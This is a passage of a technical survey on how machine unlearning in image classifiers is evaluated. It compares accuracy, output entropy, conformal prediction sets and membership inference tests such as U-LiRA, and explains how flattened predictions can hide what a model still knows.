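Four of the methods they tested were simple baselines: fine-tuning on the retain set, negative gradient, random labels, and "hiding", which deletes the forgotten class's row from the final layer so the network can no longer predict it. The other two, which they developed themselves, add random noise to the weights. Fisher forgetting adds the most noise to the weights that matter least for the retained images, as estimated from the Fisher information. Variational forgetting learns how much noise it can add in each direction without raising the loss on the retained images too much.

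The error rates on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, averaged over three random seeds, were as follows.

| Model | 100 forgotten images | Whole forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retrained | 19.3% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Negative gradient | 0.0% | 100% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Hiding | 100% | 100% |
| Fisher | 23.3% | 100% |
| Variational | 6.3% | 100% |

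The retrained model misclassified only 19.3% of the 100 images, so a method that misclassifies all of them has not forgotten them better. Hiding misclassified all 100 because it removed the label for the whole class, which also includes thousands of retained images. Its error on the test set rose to 21.0%, compared with 14.6% for the retrained model. On Lacuna-10, the retrained model misclassified 15.3% of the 100 faces, and hiding again misclassified all of them.

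Negative gradient and random labels did well only when the task was to forget a whole class. On the 100 images, both still made no errors, like the original model. Even the 88.1% error for random labels on the whole class is a little suspicious, because it is close to the 90% expected from guessing uniformly among ten classes. A retrained model never predicts the missing class, so its error on that class is 100%.

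Golatkar and colleagues next measured how many epochs of further training each network needed for its loss on the forgotten data to fall to a fixed threshold. All the baselines relearned quickly, including negative gradient and hiding, which had reached 100% error on the forgotten class. The networks with added noise took longer, closer to the time the retrained model needed. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that the baselines had changed the outputs but removed very little information from the weights.

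This is strong evidence against the baselines, because a network that had lost the information should have needed about as long as the retrained one. It is weaker evidence for the noise methods, because a damaged network may be slow to learn anything. In the test with 100 images, Fisher forgetting raised error on the retained CIFAR-10 images from zero to 8.0%, and variational forgetting raised it to 8.8%. Measuring how long these networks take to learn an unrelated new class would show how much of the delay came from damage.

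The noise methods also give an upper bound on the remaining information, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring. For Fisher forgetting on the 100 images, it was about 33,400 nats, or 334 per image, while identifying one class out of ten takes only 2.3 nats.

Golatkar and colleagues plotted the distribution of entropy on the retain, forget and test sets. The original model was as confident about the forget set as about the other training images. The retrained model was less confident about the forget set, and the noise methods produced distributions closer to the retrained model's than to the original's. With random labels, almost all the forget images had entropies near that of a uniform guess. Entropy therefore clearly distinguished this network from the retrained one, even though the network's error on the whole forgotten class was only twelve points from the target.

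### How unlearning can make images easier to find

Golatkar and colleagues give the random-label result as their example of the Streisand effect. The original model is confident about nearly all its training images. Someone with a copy of a photograph might guess from this that it was in the training data, but couldn't tell that its owner had asked for its removal. After unlearning with random labels, the removed photographs have entropies near the maximum, while other training images still have low ones. Someone could then pick out most of the removed photographs just by selecting training images with entropy above 2.2 nats.

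The attacker needs copies of the images to do this, which is realistic. For example, an employer might have an applicant's photograph and want to know whether the applicant had withdrawn it from a medical dataset. The unlearning would have revealed a fact that the employer could not have learned from the original model.

Forget accuracy gives little indication that output entropy is too high. When a prediction is nearly uniform, tiny differences in probability decide the label, so a network could be almost maximally uncertain about an image and still classify it correctly. If this happened for most of a random sample, forget accuracy could be close to the retrained model's even though the entropies were far too high.

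Spartalis and colleagues use accuracy to decide how much uncertainty LoTUS should add. They aim to make the unlearned model as accurate on the forget set as the original model is on unseen images. They justify using accuracy in place of uncertainty with Fano's inequality, under which guesses about an unknown must often be wrong if the observation they are based on leaves much uncertainty about it.

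Spartalis and colleagues apply the inequality with the image as the unknown and the model's output as the observation. An error therefore means failing to identify the image, but the accuracy they measure is for predicting its label. The inequality motivates their rule but doesn't prove that equal accuracy gives the right amount of uncertainty. Models with the same accuracy can have different entropies, so entropy still needs to be checked separately, as they did with histograms.

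### Prediction sets

When a model ranks the right label a close second, forget accuracy still counts the prediction as an error. *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for these near misses with conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of plausible ones. The paper builds these sets in three steps.

1. They run the model on a calibration set of 2,000 images that it has not trained on and record 1 − p_y for each, where p_y is the probability of the correct label.
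2. They choose a threshold q that 95% of these values fall below.
3. For a forget image, they include every class i for which 1 − p_i is less than q.

If the new images are like the calibration images, about 95% of the sets contain the correct label. For the retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the threshold averaged 0.883, so a class needed a probability above 0.117 to enter the set. A prediction of 0.6 for "truck", 0.3 for "automobile" and 0.1 for "ship" would give a set containing "truck" and "automobile". Like entropy, set size tends to grow as predictions spread out, but one can also check whether a set contains the correct label.

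Shi and colleagues removed 5,000 random images, a tenth of the training data, and looked at the ones each model then misclassified. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Misclassified | Correct label in the set | Share of misclassified | Share of forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 431 | 132 | 30.6% | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 192 | 112 | 58.3% | 2.2% |
| Random labels | 380 | 173 | 45.5% | 3.5% |
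| Gradient ascent | 30 | 2 | 6.7% | 0.04% |

The paper uses "fake forgetting" for cases where a model misclassifies a forget image but the prediction set still contains the correct label. In its main comparison of retraining, fine-tuning and random labels, this was true of more than 30% of the misclassified images for every model. A wrong top label is therefore poor evidence that the model has forgotten the correct one.

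A correct label in the set doesn't by itself show that the model remembers the image or that unlearning failed. The retrained model never trained on any of the 5,000 images, yet its sets contained the correct label for 132 of the 431 that it misclassified, because it had learned the classes from other images. Shi and colleagues say they are only criticising accuracy as a measure, not accusing the retrained model of fake forgetting, but their definition of fake forgetting still applies to it.

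The share of misclassified images is also a bad way to rank methods. Gradient ascent has one of the lowest shares, at 6.7%, but it misclassified only 30 images, so it hardly changed the model's answers. Fine-tuning looks almost twice as bad as retraining on this measure, mainly because it misclassified fewer than half as many images. As a share of the whole forget set, the two are almost equal.

The threshold can also change the result. When Shi and colleagues removed half the training data instead of a tenth, the retrained model's share rose from 30.6% to 57.3%. Its threshold rose from 0.883 to 0.984, so a class needed a probability of only 0.016 to enter the set. With less training data, the model was worse on unseen images, so the procedure admitted less likely labels. That probably explains much of the increase. The retrained model never saw the removed images, so none of the increase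 can come from memory of them.

Shi and colleagues calculate an overall score by dividing the share of sets that contain the correct label by the average number of labels in a set. Like Kurmanji and colleagues, they take the retrained model as the target for privacy but not for removing a bias, where they want the ratio to be as low as possible. The two parts are more informative than the ratio because differences in them can cancel. On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0.872, very close to the retrained model's 0.864, but its sets contained the correct label more often (98.7% against 94.1%) and were slightly larger.

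### What the size of the sets adds

Set size is more useful than the fake-forgetting count for judging how uncertain a model has become. Shi and colleagues also removed a tenth of the 200-class Tiny ImageNet dataset from a vision transformer. Results for three of the models show that accuracy can miss a large change in uncertainty.

| Model | Error on forget set | Labels per set, forget images | Labels per set, test images |
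|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 14.7% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 17.3% | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Random labels | 26.9% | 17.9 | 8.6 |

Bad Teacher nearly matched the retrained model's accuracy. But its label sets were about three times as large as the retrained model's on both forget and test images, so it had made the network less certain about both. Random labels left 73% of the forget images correctly classified but raised their average set size to almost 18 labels, so many of them must have been classified correctly with high uncertainty. These sets were also twice as large as those for test images, and that difference lets someone pick out the forgotten images.

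Sometimes forgetting should add no uncertainty. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used a published method to select the tenth of CIFAR-10 that was hardest to forget. The retrained model classified all of these images correctly, and its sets contained exactly one label each. Random labels produced an error of 21.3% and sets averaging 6.8 labels, so the method changed the model's output on these images far more than leaving them out of training would have. Fine-tuning matched retraining on both accuracy and set size, but neither measure could show whether it had removed anything.

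### Why prediction sets are harder to read in class forgetting

After class forgetting, prediction sets can contain the correct label because of how the evaluator calibrated them. Let α be the share of all prediction sets allowed to miss the correct label, 5% in these experiments, and let π be the share of calibration images that come from the forgotten data. Then at most α/π of the forgotten images can have sets that miss the correct label. With one forgotten class out of ten, this limit is 0.05/0.1, or half, so at least half of the forgotten images must have sets that contain the correct label, even if the model has never trained on the class.

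If all the calibration images come from the forgotten class, π is 1 and the figure rises to 95%. A retrained model gives that class almost no probability, so a set must include nearly every class to include the correct label. This is probably what happened when Shi and colleagues removed a CIFAR-10 class. The threshold for the forgotten class was 1.000, and the retrained model's sets contained all ten labels. Such a set doesn't show whether entropy is high or low, because a model that was 99% sure an automobile was a truck could also produce one, as long as every other class had a tiny probability.

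Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025) derive this limit in *Conformal Unlearning* but draw a stronger conclusion from their experiments. They removed groups of similar images from CIFAR-100 and retrained the model. Accuracy on the removed images fell by more than 40%, but most of the prediction sets still contained the correct label, and the sets averaged only about 20 of the 100 labels. They conclude that the model retained substantial knowledge about the forgotten data.

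The small size of the sets suggests that the model could narrow down the answer. But the retrained model had not seen the removed images, so it must have learned to recognize their classes from the retain set or from earlier training. The sets often contain the correct label, but this is less informative because the calibration may have guaranteed much of it.

Alkhatib and colleagues propose that label sets should usually contain the correct label for retained data and usually exclude it for forgotten data. This goal does not refer to a retrained model. They count only sets up to a chosen size, because a very large set reveals little. With 20 classes, for instance, they suggest that including a confidential label might be harmless in a set of ten labels but might not be in a set of five.

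This goal suits making a classifier stop recognizing a class, but not deleting a few photographs on request. Alkhatib and colleagues exclude the forgetting of random samples, and say that approximating a retrained model is suitable in that case.

### Which measure to rely on

For class forgetting, accuracy is the better first check. The evaluator knows without retraining a model that accuracy on the forgotten class should be zero, so a clearly higher value means failure. In Golatkar and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning left 90% of the forgotten class correctly classified, so it fails this check. Accuracy can't distinguish between methods that all reach zero. Entropy can then separate nearly uniform predictions from the retrained model's less even ones, and the predicted labels show whether a method assigns the forgotten images to the same look-alike classes as the retrained model does.

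For random-sample forgetting, entropy is usually more useful than accuracy, because the retrained model still classifies most of the forget set correctly. The vision transformer that Foster and colleagues retrained got 98.8% of 100 removed CIFAR-10 images right, so a model that had forgotten nothing and got all 100 right would differ from it by about one image. Entropy can also reveal a difference in confidence on the other 99, if the evaluator compares it with the retrained model's entropy.

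Accuracy can still expose a failure when the retrained model generalises poorly. In Golatkar and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning, negative gradient and random labels all gave 0% error on the 100 images, while the retrained model gave 19.3%, which was enough to rule out all three methods. Accuracy, like entropy, has to be compared with the retrained model's. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) does this in a benchmark of 18 methods by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set by the retrained model's and measuring how far the result is from 1.

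On the 100 images, a model with no errors would have a ratio of 100/80.7, or 1.24, and a deviation of 0.24. Hiding would have a ratio of 0 and a deviation of 1, so it is correctly scored as further from the target than doing nothing. Cadet and colleagues use the ratio only for random-sample forgetting. In class forgetting, the retrained model's accuracy is zero, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

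A method can also match the retrained model on both accuracy and uncertainty. In Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, misclassified 8.7% of the forget images, compared with 8.6% for the retrained model. Its prediction sets averaged 1.07 labels, compared with 1.09. These are averages over 5,000 images, so the two models could still be wrong or uncertain about different ones.

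## Turning entropy into a membership test

Someone who asks for a deletion needs an answer about their own photographs, which averages over the forget set can't provide. A membership test gives a result for each image, and many unlearning papers use one based on output entropy.

### The entropy test step by step

Golatkar and colleagues used an early form of the test in *Forgetting Outside the Box*. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a typical later version, which has four steps when the reference is a retrained model.

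1. The evaluator runs the unlearned model on retained images and on test images, and computes the entropy of each prediction.
2. They label the retained images "member" and the test images "non-member", and fit a threshold or a logistic regression that separates the two groups by entropy.
3. They apply this rule to the forget set and record the share of images that it labels as members.
4. They repeat these steps with a retrained model and compare the two shares.

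Suppose 95% of the retained images and 70% of the test images have entropy below a threshold of 0.1 nats. The rule labels all of these as members, so it is right about 95% of the retained images but only 30% of the test images. After random-sample forgetting, a retrained model's entropies on the forget images should be much like those on test images. The rule should therefore label about 70% of the forget images as members, even though the model never trained on them. If it labels 94% of them as members for an unlearned model, that would suggest the model still responds to them as it does to training images. A figure of 5% would also be a failure, because the forget images would have much higher entropy than new ones.

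Golatkar and colleagues take a share above the retrained model's to mean that the method has not forgotten the images, and a share below it as a possible sign of the Streisand effect. In their experiments, fine-tuning failed to forget and Fisher forgetting may have overshot. Each forget set had only 25 images, so one image moved the share by four percentage points.

The evaluator should also check that the rule can separate members from non-members. With 45,000 retained images and 10,000 test images, a rule that labels every image a member is right 82% of the time, but it gives the same share of members for every model. Using equal numbers of retained and test images avoids this. He, Li and colleagues (2022) compared nine membership attacks on image classifiers in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* and found that the distance between the entropy distributions of members and non-members predicted an attack's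 success much better than overfitting did. If the retained and test images have nearly the same entropies, no threshold can separate them, and a match between the unlearned and retrained models is very weak evidence of forgetting.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Papers report these results under names such as "MIA", for membership inference attack, but the same score can have opposite meanings in different papers. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) and *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) both follow a 2023 paper by Jia and colleagues, but one treats a high score as good and the other treats a low score as good. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods, also treats a high score as the expected result of effective unlearning.

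| Source | What the score measures | Value treated as good |
|---|---|---|
| Golatkar and colleagues | Share of forget images labelled as members | The retrained model's |
| *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* | Share labelled as non-members | High (its own method gets 0.99) |
| *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* | How often the attack is correct | Low, close to 0.5 |
| *MUBox* | Share labelled as non-members | High |

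Retraining usually doesn't produce a member share near zero, or a non-member share near 100%, so neither is the right goal. The *MUBox* results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show this. The figures are the percentages of forget images that the entropy test labelled as non-members.

| Model | 1,000 images from one class | 1,000 images from all classes | One whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
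| Retrained | 18.8 | 23.5 | 62.4 |
| SCRUB | 4.4 | 2.0 | 57.4 |
| Bad Teacher | 99.9 | 22.7 | 100 |
| SalUn | 100 | 17.7 | 100 |

If a high share meant good forgetting, Bad Teacher and SalUn would easily beat retraining in two of the three settings. In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues conclude that the entropy score doesn't reliably reflect how well retraining forgets. It seems more likely that the score is being compared with the wrong target. The retrained model had never trained on the 1,000 images from all classes, but it classified 90.1% of them correctly and was confident enough that the test labelled 76.5% of them as members.

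With 1,000 images removed from one class, the original model, with no unlearning applied, was 16 points from the retrained model on this measure, while Bad Teacher was 81 points away.

Matching the retrained model's share is not enough either, because a model can do so and still behave differently. When the images came from all classes, Bad Teacher's share was 22.7%, within a point of the retrained model's 23.5%. But Bad Teacher misclassified only 1.3% of those images, compared with 9.9% for the retrained model.

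### Confident mistakes and modified entropy

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, object that the entropy test ignores the correct label. The test therefore labels an image as a member even when the network's prediction is confident but wrong, which usually means the network hasn't trained on that image.

Their modified entropy uses the correct label y:

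M(p, y) = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_(i≠y) p_i log(1 − p_i).

The term for the correct label falls to zero as p_y approaches 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Each of the other terms grows with the probability of its own wrong label. The values below are in nats, for ten classes.

| Prediction | Entropy | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on the right label, the rest spread evenly | 0.078 | 0.0001 |
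| 0.1 on every class | 2.303 | 2.167 |
| 0.99 on a wrong label, the rest spread evenly | 0.078 | 11.35 |

A low modified entropy therefore requires the prediction to be both confident and right.

The change improved Song and Mittal's attack much more on some datasets than on others. Half of the examples in their tests were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 78.1% on Location30, which records places people visited, and from 60.2% to 67.7% on the hospital records of Texas100. On CIFAR-100, the only image dataset in their main experiments, it rose only from 73.3% to 73.6%. The CIFAR-100 network classified 83.0% of test images correctly, against 60.7% of test records for Location30 and 52.3% for Texas100, so it probably made fewer confident mistakes for the new formula to correct. Using only the probability of the correct label came within two percentage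 points of modified entropy on all three datasets, so most of the gain came from knowing the label.

Song and Mittal also tested MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a network's predicted probabilities without changing its weights or predicted labels. On Location30, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the plain entropy attack from 61.6% to 52.1%, which is close to guessing, although the network had forgotten nothing. The modified-entropy attack was still right 68.8% of the time.

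Confident mistakes are especially important after class forgetting, because a network correctly retrained without the automobile class may confidently classify an automobile as a truck. In *Unlearning Comparator*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) continued fine-tuning a network on the retained classes after its forget accuracy had reached zero. As its outputs on the forgotten class moved closer to the retrained model's, its result on the entropy test got worse. The test labelled more of the forgotten images as members because the network was becoming confident in its wrong answers.

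Lee and colleagues propose a score that compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. They look for the threshold, on either entropy or the largest probability, that best separates the two models' outputs on the forgotten class. The score is 1 if no threshold separates them and falls towards 0 as the separation improves. It rose from about 0.4 to about 0.8 during the fine-tuning. Two retrained models would also differ a little, so an evaluator would need to score one against the other to know how close to 1 a good method could get.

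Modified entropy would correctly treat an automobile that the network classifies as a truck as a non-member. It would also treat automobiles as non-members if an unlearning method had trained the network to classify them as frogs, so it too needs the retrained model as a reference. The rule fitted to modified entropy failed completely in two of the three *MUBox* settings above, where it labelled every forget image as a non-member for the original model, which had trained on all of them.

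### Why one threshold for all images is weak

Song and Mittal also gave each class its own threshold, which raised attack accuracy on Texas100 by 0.6 to 3.6 points. But images of the same class can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose the network's output for a clear photograph of a cat has an entropy of 0.02 nats if the network trained on the photograph and 0.05 if it didn't. For a photograph of a cat half hidden behind a sofa, the values are 0.6 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.1 labels the clear photograph as a member and the obscured one as a non-member, whether or not the network trained on them. No single threshold gets all four cases right, but separate thresholds of 0.03 for the clear photograph and 1.0 for the obscured one do.

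Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore built a test with a separate rule for each image. They call it U-LiRA because it adapts LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), an existing membership attack, to unlearning. For one image, it works as follows.

1. The evaluator trains many networks on random samples of the data that include the image, and then applies the unlearning method to remove it from each.
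2. They train many other networks without the image.
3. For every network, they compute the score log(p_y / (1 − p_y)), where p_y is the probability of the image's correct label. This spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1.
4. They fit one normal distribution to the scores of the unlearned networks and another to the scores of the networks that never trained on the image.
5. They compute the same score for the model under test and see which distribution makes it more likely.

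The extra networks are called shadow models. Suppose the scores average 5 for the unlearned shadow models and 3 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, its score is 4.6. That score is 3.3 times as likely under the unlearned models' distribution as under the others', so the test gives a 77% probability that the model trained on the image and then unlearned it. U-LiRA uses the correct label's probability, but an evaluator could make the same comparison with entropies.

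### How much the simpler tests had missed

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each containing 200 images of one class. Half of the 10,240 resulting networks served as shadow models, and the other half were tested. For every image, U-LiRA had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

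They compared U-LiRA with the strongest one-rule test they tried, a logistic regression trained on half of the forget images and an equal number of unseen images from the same class, then tested on the rest. Before any unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time.

After unlearning with SCRUB or a method that encourages sparse weights, the simpler test was right less than 55% of the time, which looks like nearly complete forgetting. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the simpler test were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62%.

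The per-image results also showed harm that an average can hide. Every method left some forget images easier to identify than before unlearning. NegGrad+ also made membership easier to detect for nearly 70% of the retained images in the class studied, so one person's deletion request could reduce other people's privacy.

The exact figures may not apply to better-trained networks. Hayes and colleagues' networks averaged only 73% accuracy on test images and were trained without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that usually helps a network generalise. In a study by He and colleagues, augmentation considerably weakened existing membership attacks.

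U-LiRA can also miss traces because it assumes that scores are normally distributed. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned networks' scores formed two peaks. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that fitted the score distribution more flexibly was right nearly 80%.

### What recent studies use

Few evaluators can train thousands of networks. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) uses a simple membership test because Hayes and colleagues' test takes too much computation for large models and datasets. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) points out that simple tests and U-LiRA usually agree about which of two methods is better. That agreement justifies a simple test for someone developing a method, but not for someone judging a deletion request, who needs to know how much information can still leak.

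Studies from 2025 and 2026 use both kinds of test. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) trains a logistic regression on the loss, the entropy, the largest probability and the gap between the two largest probabilities. In *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, Li and colleagues use U-LiRA, which they describe as the strongest per-image test for unlearning so far.

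*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies U-LiRA to class forgetting on CIFAR-10 and reports attack accuracies from 67.7% to 98.3% across unlearning methods, where 50% would be ideal. But the study used only three unlearned shadow models and three retrained ones, which is very few for estimating the mean and spread of each distribution.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a per-image score that takes less compute and is based on RMIA, another membership attack. It divides the model's probability for the correct label by the average probability from four networks trained only on the retain set, then takes the logarithm. Those four networks also give an easy image a high probability, so the ratio partly corrects for difficulty. The paper compares this score with the retrained model's and notes that such attacks cannot certify that nothing has leaked.

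*SMI* (2026) compares several methods, including LiRA, RMIA and the newer RULI. RULI, from *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), separates two measurements that U-LiRA combines. One compares the unlearned model's behaviour on forget images with its behaviour on held-out images, and the other compares its behaviour on forget images with a retrained model's. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that U-LiRA simulates only forgotten and unseen images. The paper's own attack also tries to identify retained images.

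### When the retrained model fails the test

A membership test can seem to find traces of the forget set even in a retrained model. For example, the forget set may contain easier images than the test set, so more of them are classified as members. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, correct for this by running the evaluation twice and swapping the forget and test images the second time. In that second run, the original model trains on the former test images and then unlearns them.

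Suppose the attack labels 60% of the forget images and 50% of the test images as members on a retrained model, a difference of +10 points. After the swap, the retrained model still trains on the same retain set, so the difference is −10 points and the average is zero. If a model keeps traces of the images it unlearned, the attack labels those images as members more often in both runs, and the differences don't cancel.

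Tu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several attacks, including one based on modified entropy. On their scale, 1 means the attacker has no advantage. Retraining scored 0.993, selective synaptic dampening (which shrinks the weights most important to the forget set) 0.888, SalUn 0.689 and no unlearning 0.587.

Selective synaptic dampening was the best approximate method on the corrected scale, but it looked worse than no unlearning when measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a conventional measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Its AUC was 0.756, compared with 0.620 for no unlearning. The attacks were also fairly weak, since a model that had forgotten nothing still scored 0.587 on the corrected scale.

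### What a passed test supports

If an unlearned model passes, the evaluator can say that this particular test found no trace of the individual images. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the same test detected those images in the original model. If the test was right only 52% of the time before unlearning, a drop to 50% afterwards is almost no evidence of forgetting.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of the class. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) tests whether LiRA and RMIA can separate forgotten training images from the corresponding test images. Both attacks get an AUC close to 0.5 against its method, which is good evidence that the individual images are hard to pick out. But a model that recognised every automobile with 99% confidence, whether or not it had trained on that image, would also get 0.5, because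 the attacks depend on a difference between the two groups. A retrained model should pass too, though its features may still distinguish classes it has never seen, as Cai and colleagues' linear probe showed.

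## When high entropy hides what the model still knows

A model can give nearly uniform predictions on the forget set and still retain everything it learned about those images. Raising a model's output entropy by arithmetic alone, with no unlearning, is the easiest way to show this.

### Flattening predictions without forgetting

Suppose a ten-class model gives a picture of a cat a score of 8 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. If we divide all the scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax, we get these predictions.

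| T | Probability of "cat" | Probability of each other class | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.0003 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.451 | 0.061 | 1.895 |
| 8 | 0.232 | 0.085 | 2.229 |

At T = 8 the entropy is 97% of the ten-class maximum of 2.303. But "cat" has the highest probability at every temperature, because dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. Anyone who knows T can also recover the original probabilities by raising each new probability to the power T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

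Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 8 has the same effect on the outputs as a temperature of 8, but without a visible temperature setting. It leaves every representation unchanged. Multiplying the weights and biases by 8 restores the original model, so the division can't have removed anything.

An evaluator would catch this crude version by plotting entropy on the retain set, because it rises there too. Some unlearning methods flatten predictions only on the forget set, so entropy on the retain set looks normal.

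Real predictions can also be close to random and still favour the right label. When Chundawat and colleagues used Bad Teacher to make a ResNet-18 forget pictures of babies, the resulting model's ZRF of 0.98 suggested nearly random outputs. But it still assigned 77% of those pictures to the correct class, people, out of twenty broad classes, while guessing would get 5%. The retrained model did even better, so this accuracy isn't a fault, but it does show that nearly random outputs can still identify most of the babies as people.

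### Methods that train for uncertainty

Bad Teacher uses three networks. The student, which becomes the unlearned model, starts with the original model's weights. The competent teacher is the original model, and the incompetent teacher has random weights and no training. For an image x, the student minimises

L(x) = (1 − u) · KL(T_good(x) ‖ S(x)) + u · KL(T_bad(x) ‖ S(x)),

where S is the student, T_good and T_bad are the teachers, and u is 1 for a forget image and 0 for a retained one. Chundawat and colleagues train on all the forget images and a small sample of the retained ones. By imitating the untrained network, the student learns to give nearly flat predictions on the forget set.

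They argue that this removes the information found only in the forget images and keeps what other images of the same class could have supplied. But the loss can't make that distinction. It compares output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which images a piece of information came from, and it has no term for the hidden layers.

Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, train towards the uniform distribution directly. In the first stage of their method, they minimise KL(p ‖ uniform) on the forget images, where p is the model's prediction. For K classes,

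KL(p ‖ uniform) = Σ_k p_k log(K p_k) = log K − H(p),

so minimising this loss is the same thing as maximising the output entropy. (Their abstract describes the stage as maximising the divergence, but only minimising it makes the predictions uniform.)

WSS-CL and Bad Teacher use the divergence in opposite directions, which affects how much probability the forgotten class keeps. In WSS-CL, a prediction that gives the forgotten class zero probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine has a loss of only log 10 − log 9, or 0.105. In Bad Teacher, with an exactly uniform incompetent teacher, the same prediction would have an infinite loss, because that direction of the divergence grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. Bad Teacher therefore trains the student to keep about a tenth of the probability on the forgotten class, while a retrained model would give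 it almost none.

Tran and Le say that uniform outputs effectively erase the connection between the forget images and individual classes. Their second stage does act on the representations, pulling each forget image's representation towards that of an altered copy of the same image and pushing it away from those of retained images. But the loss doesn't push forget images away from one another. After class forgetting, this could leave the forgotten class in a region of its own, where a new classifier could easily separate it from the other classes. Tran and Le evaluate the method with accuracy, a membership attack and running time, none of which would detect this.

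### Why the training target is poor evidence

High entropy is evidence of forgetting only if it is more common in models that have forgotten than in models that haven't. Suppose that when a method doesn't target entropy, 80% of the models that have forgotten show high entropy, and 10% of those that haven't also do. Seeing high entropy then multiplies the odds of forgetting by eight. If the method trains the model to have high entropy and nearly always succeeds, the figures might be 99% and 98%, and seeing high entropy barely changes the odds.

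A second output-based score may not help much. Chundawat and colleagues also ran a membership attack on the forget images. For rockets in a ResNet-18, its average probability of membership was 0.98 with the original model, 0.52 with the retrained model and 0.00 with Bad Teacher. In all ten of their CIFAR-100 cases, the figure was lower for Bad Teacher than for the retrained model. They treat lower values as better, but an attack that infers membership from confidence will give a low probability for any image with a flat prediction, whatever the weights contain.

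### How the last layer can do the work

A network can meet a uniform target without changing its representations. For example, suppose the last hidden layer of a ten-class network has one activation per class, which is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. If the output layer multiplies each activation by 8 to get that class's score, an image of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, as before.

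Changing the one weight that connects the cat activation to the "cat" score from 8 to 0 makes every score for a cat image 0, so the prediction is uniform and the entropy is log 10. Predictions for images of the other nine classes don't change. Cat images still have a representation that no other class shares, and setting the weight back to 8 restores the original classifier.

Trained networks can come close to this arrangement. In neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, the representations of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages spread as far apart as possible. A last layer with biases can then assign any scores to each average, including ten equal scores for one class and the original scores for the rest.

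Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for accuracy in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. If the original model shows neural collapse, changing only the last layer can bring forget accuracy close to zero and preserve accuracy on the retained classes. They also ran existing unlearning methods with all but the last layer frozen and got accuracies comparable to those from training the whole network. Their experiments don't include Bad Teacher or a uniform target, so the extension to entropy rests on the argument above.

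*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports that several existing methods make the forgotten class's bias negative, which lowers that class's score by the same amount for every image. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore comes from this change to the last layer.

Bad Teacher and WSS-CL don't freeze the earlier layers, so the representations can move, but there is a reason to expect the class to move as a group. For a prediction s and a target t, the derivative of Bad Teacher's loss with respect to the class scores is s − t. If the original model gives all cats nearly the same prediction and they all have nearly the same target, the loss pushes their representations in nearly the same direction. The push fades as the predictions approach the target, so the loss may do little to separate the cats from each other. This is a simplification, because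 training changes the weights and not the representations directly, and a weight change affects each image differently.

### Being uncertain about the right images

A network that is uncertain about cats and confident about everything else must still be able to distinguish cats from everything else. Chundawat and colleagues similarly argue that if a model misclassifies every Boeing but handles other unseen aeroplanes normally, it must still contain the information about Boeings that it uses to get them wrong. The argument applies equally to a model that gives flat predictions only for Boeings.

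The consequence is worse for random-sample forgetting. Suppose the forget set is 5,000 random photographs, and the unlearned model gives them uniform predictions but is confident about new photographs of the same classes. Because the classes are the same, the model can treat the two groups differently only if its weights contain information specific to the 5,000 photographs, which unlearning was supposed to remove. That information is in the weights even if no outsider notices the Streisand effect.

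### Relearning a class without any images

*Source-Free Class Relearning* tests how much of a forgotten class someone can recover from the unlearned model alone. The person has the weights and knows which class is missing, but has no images and no copy of the original model. The paper runs this test on CIFAR-10.

1. Draw random vectors from a normal distribution and feed them to the last layer as if they were representations of images.
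2. For each of the nine retained classes, collect 500,000 vectors that the last layer assigns to it.
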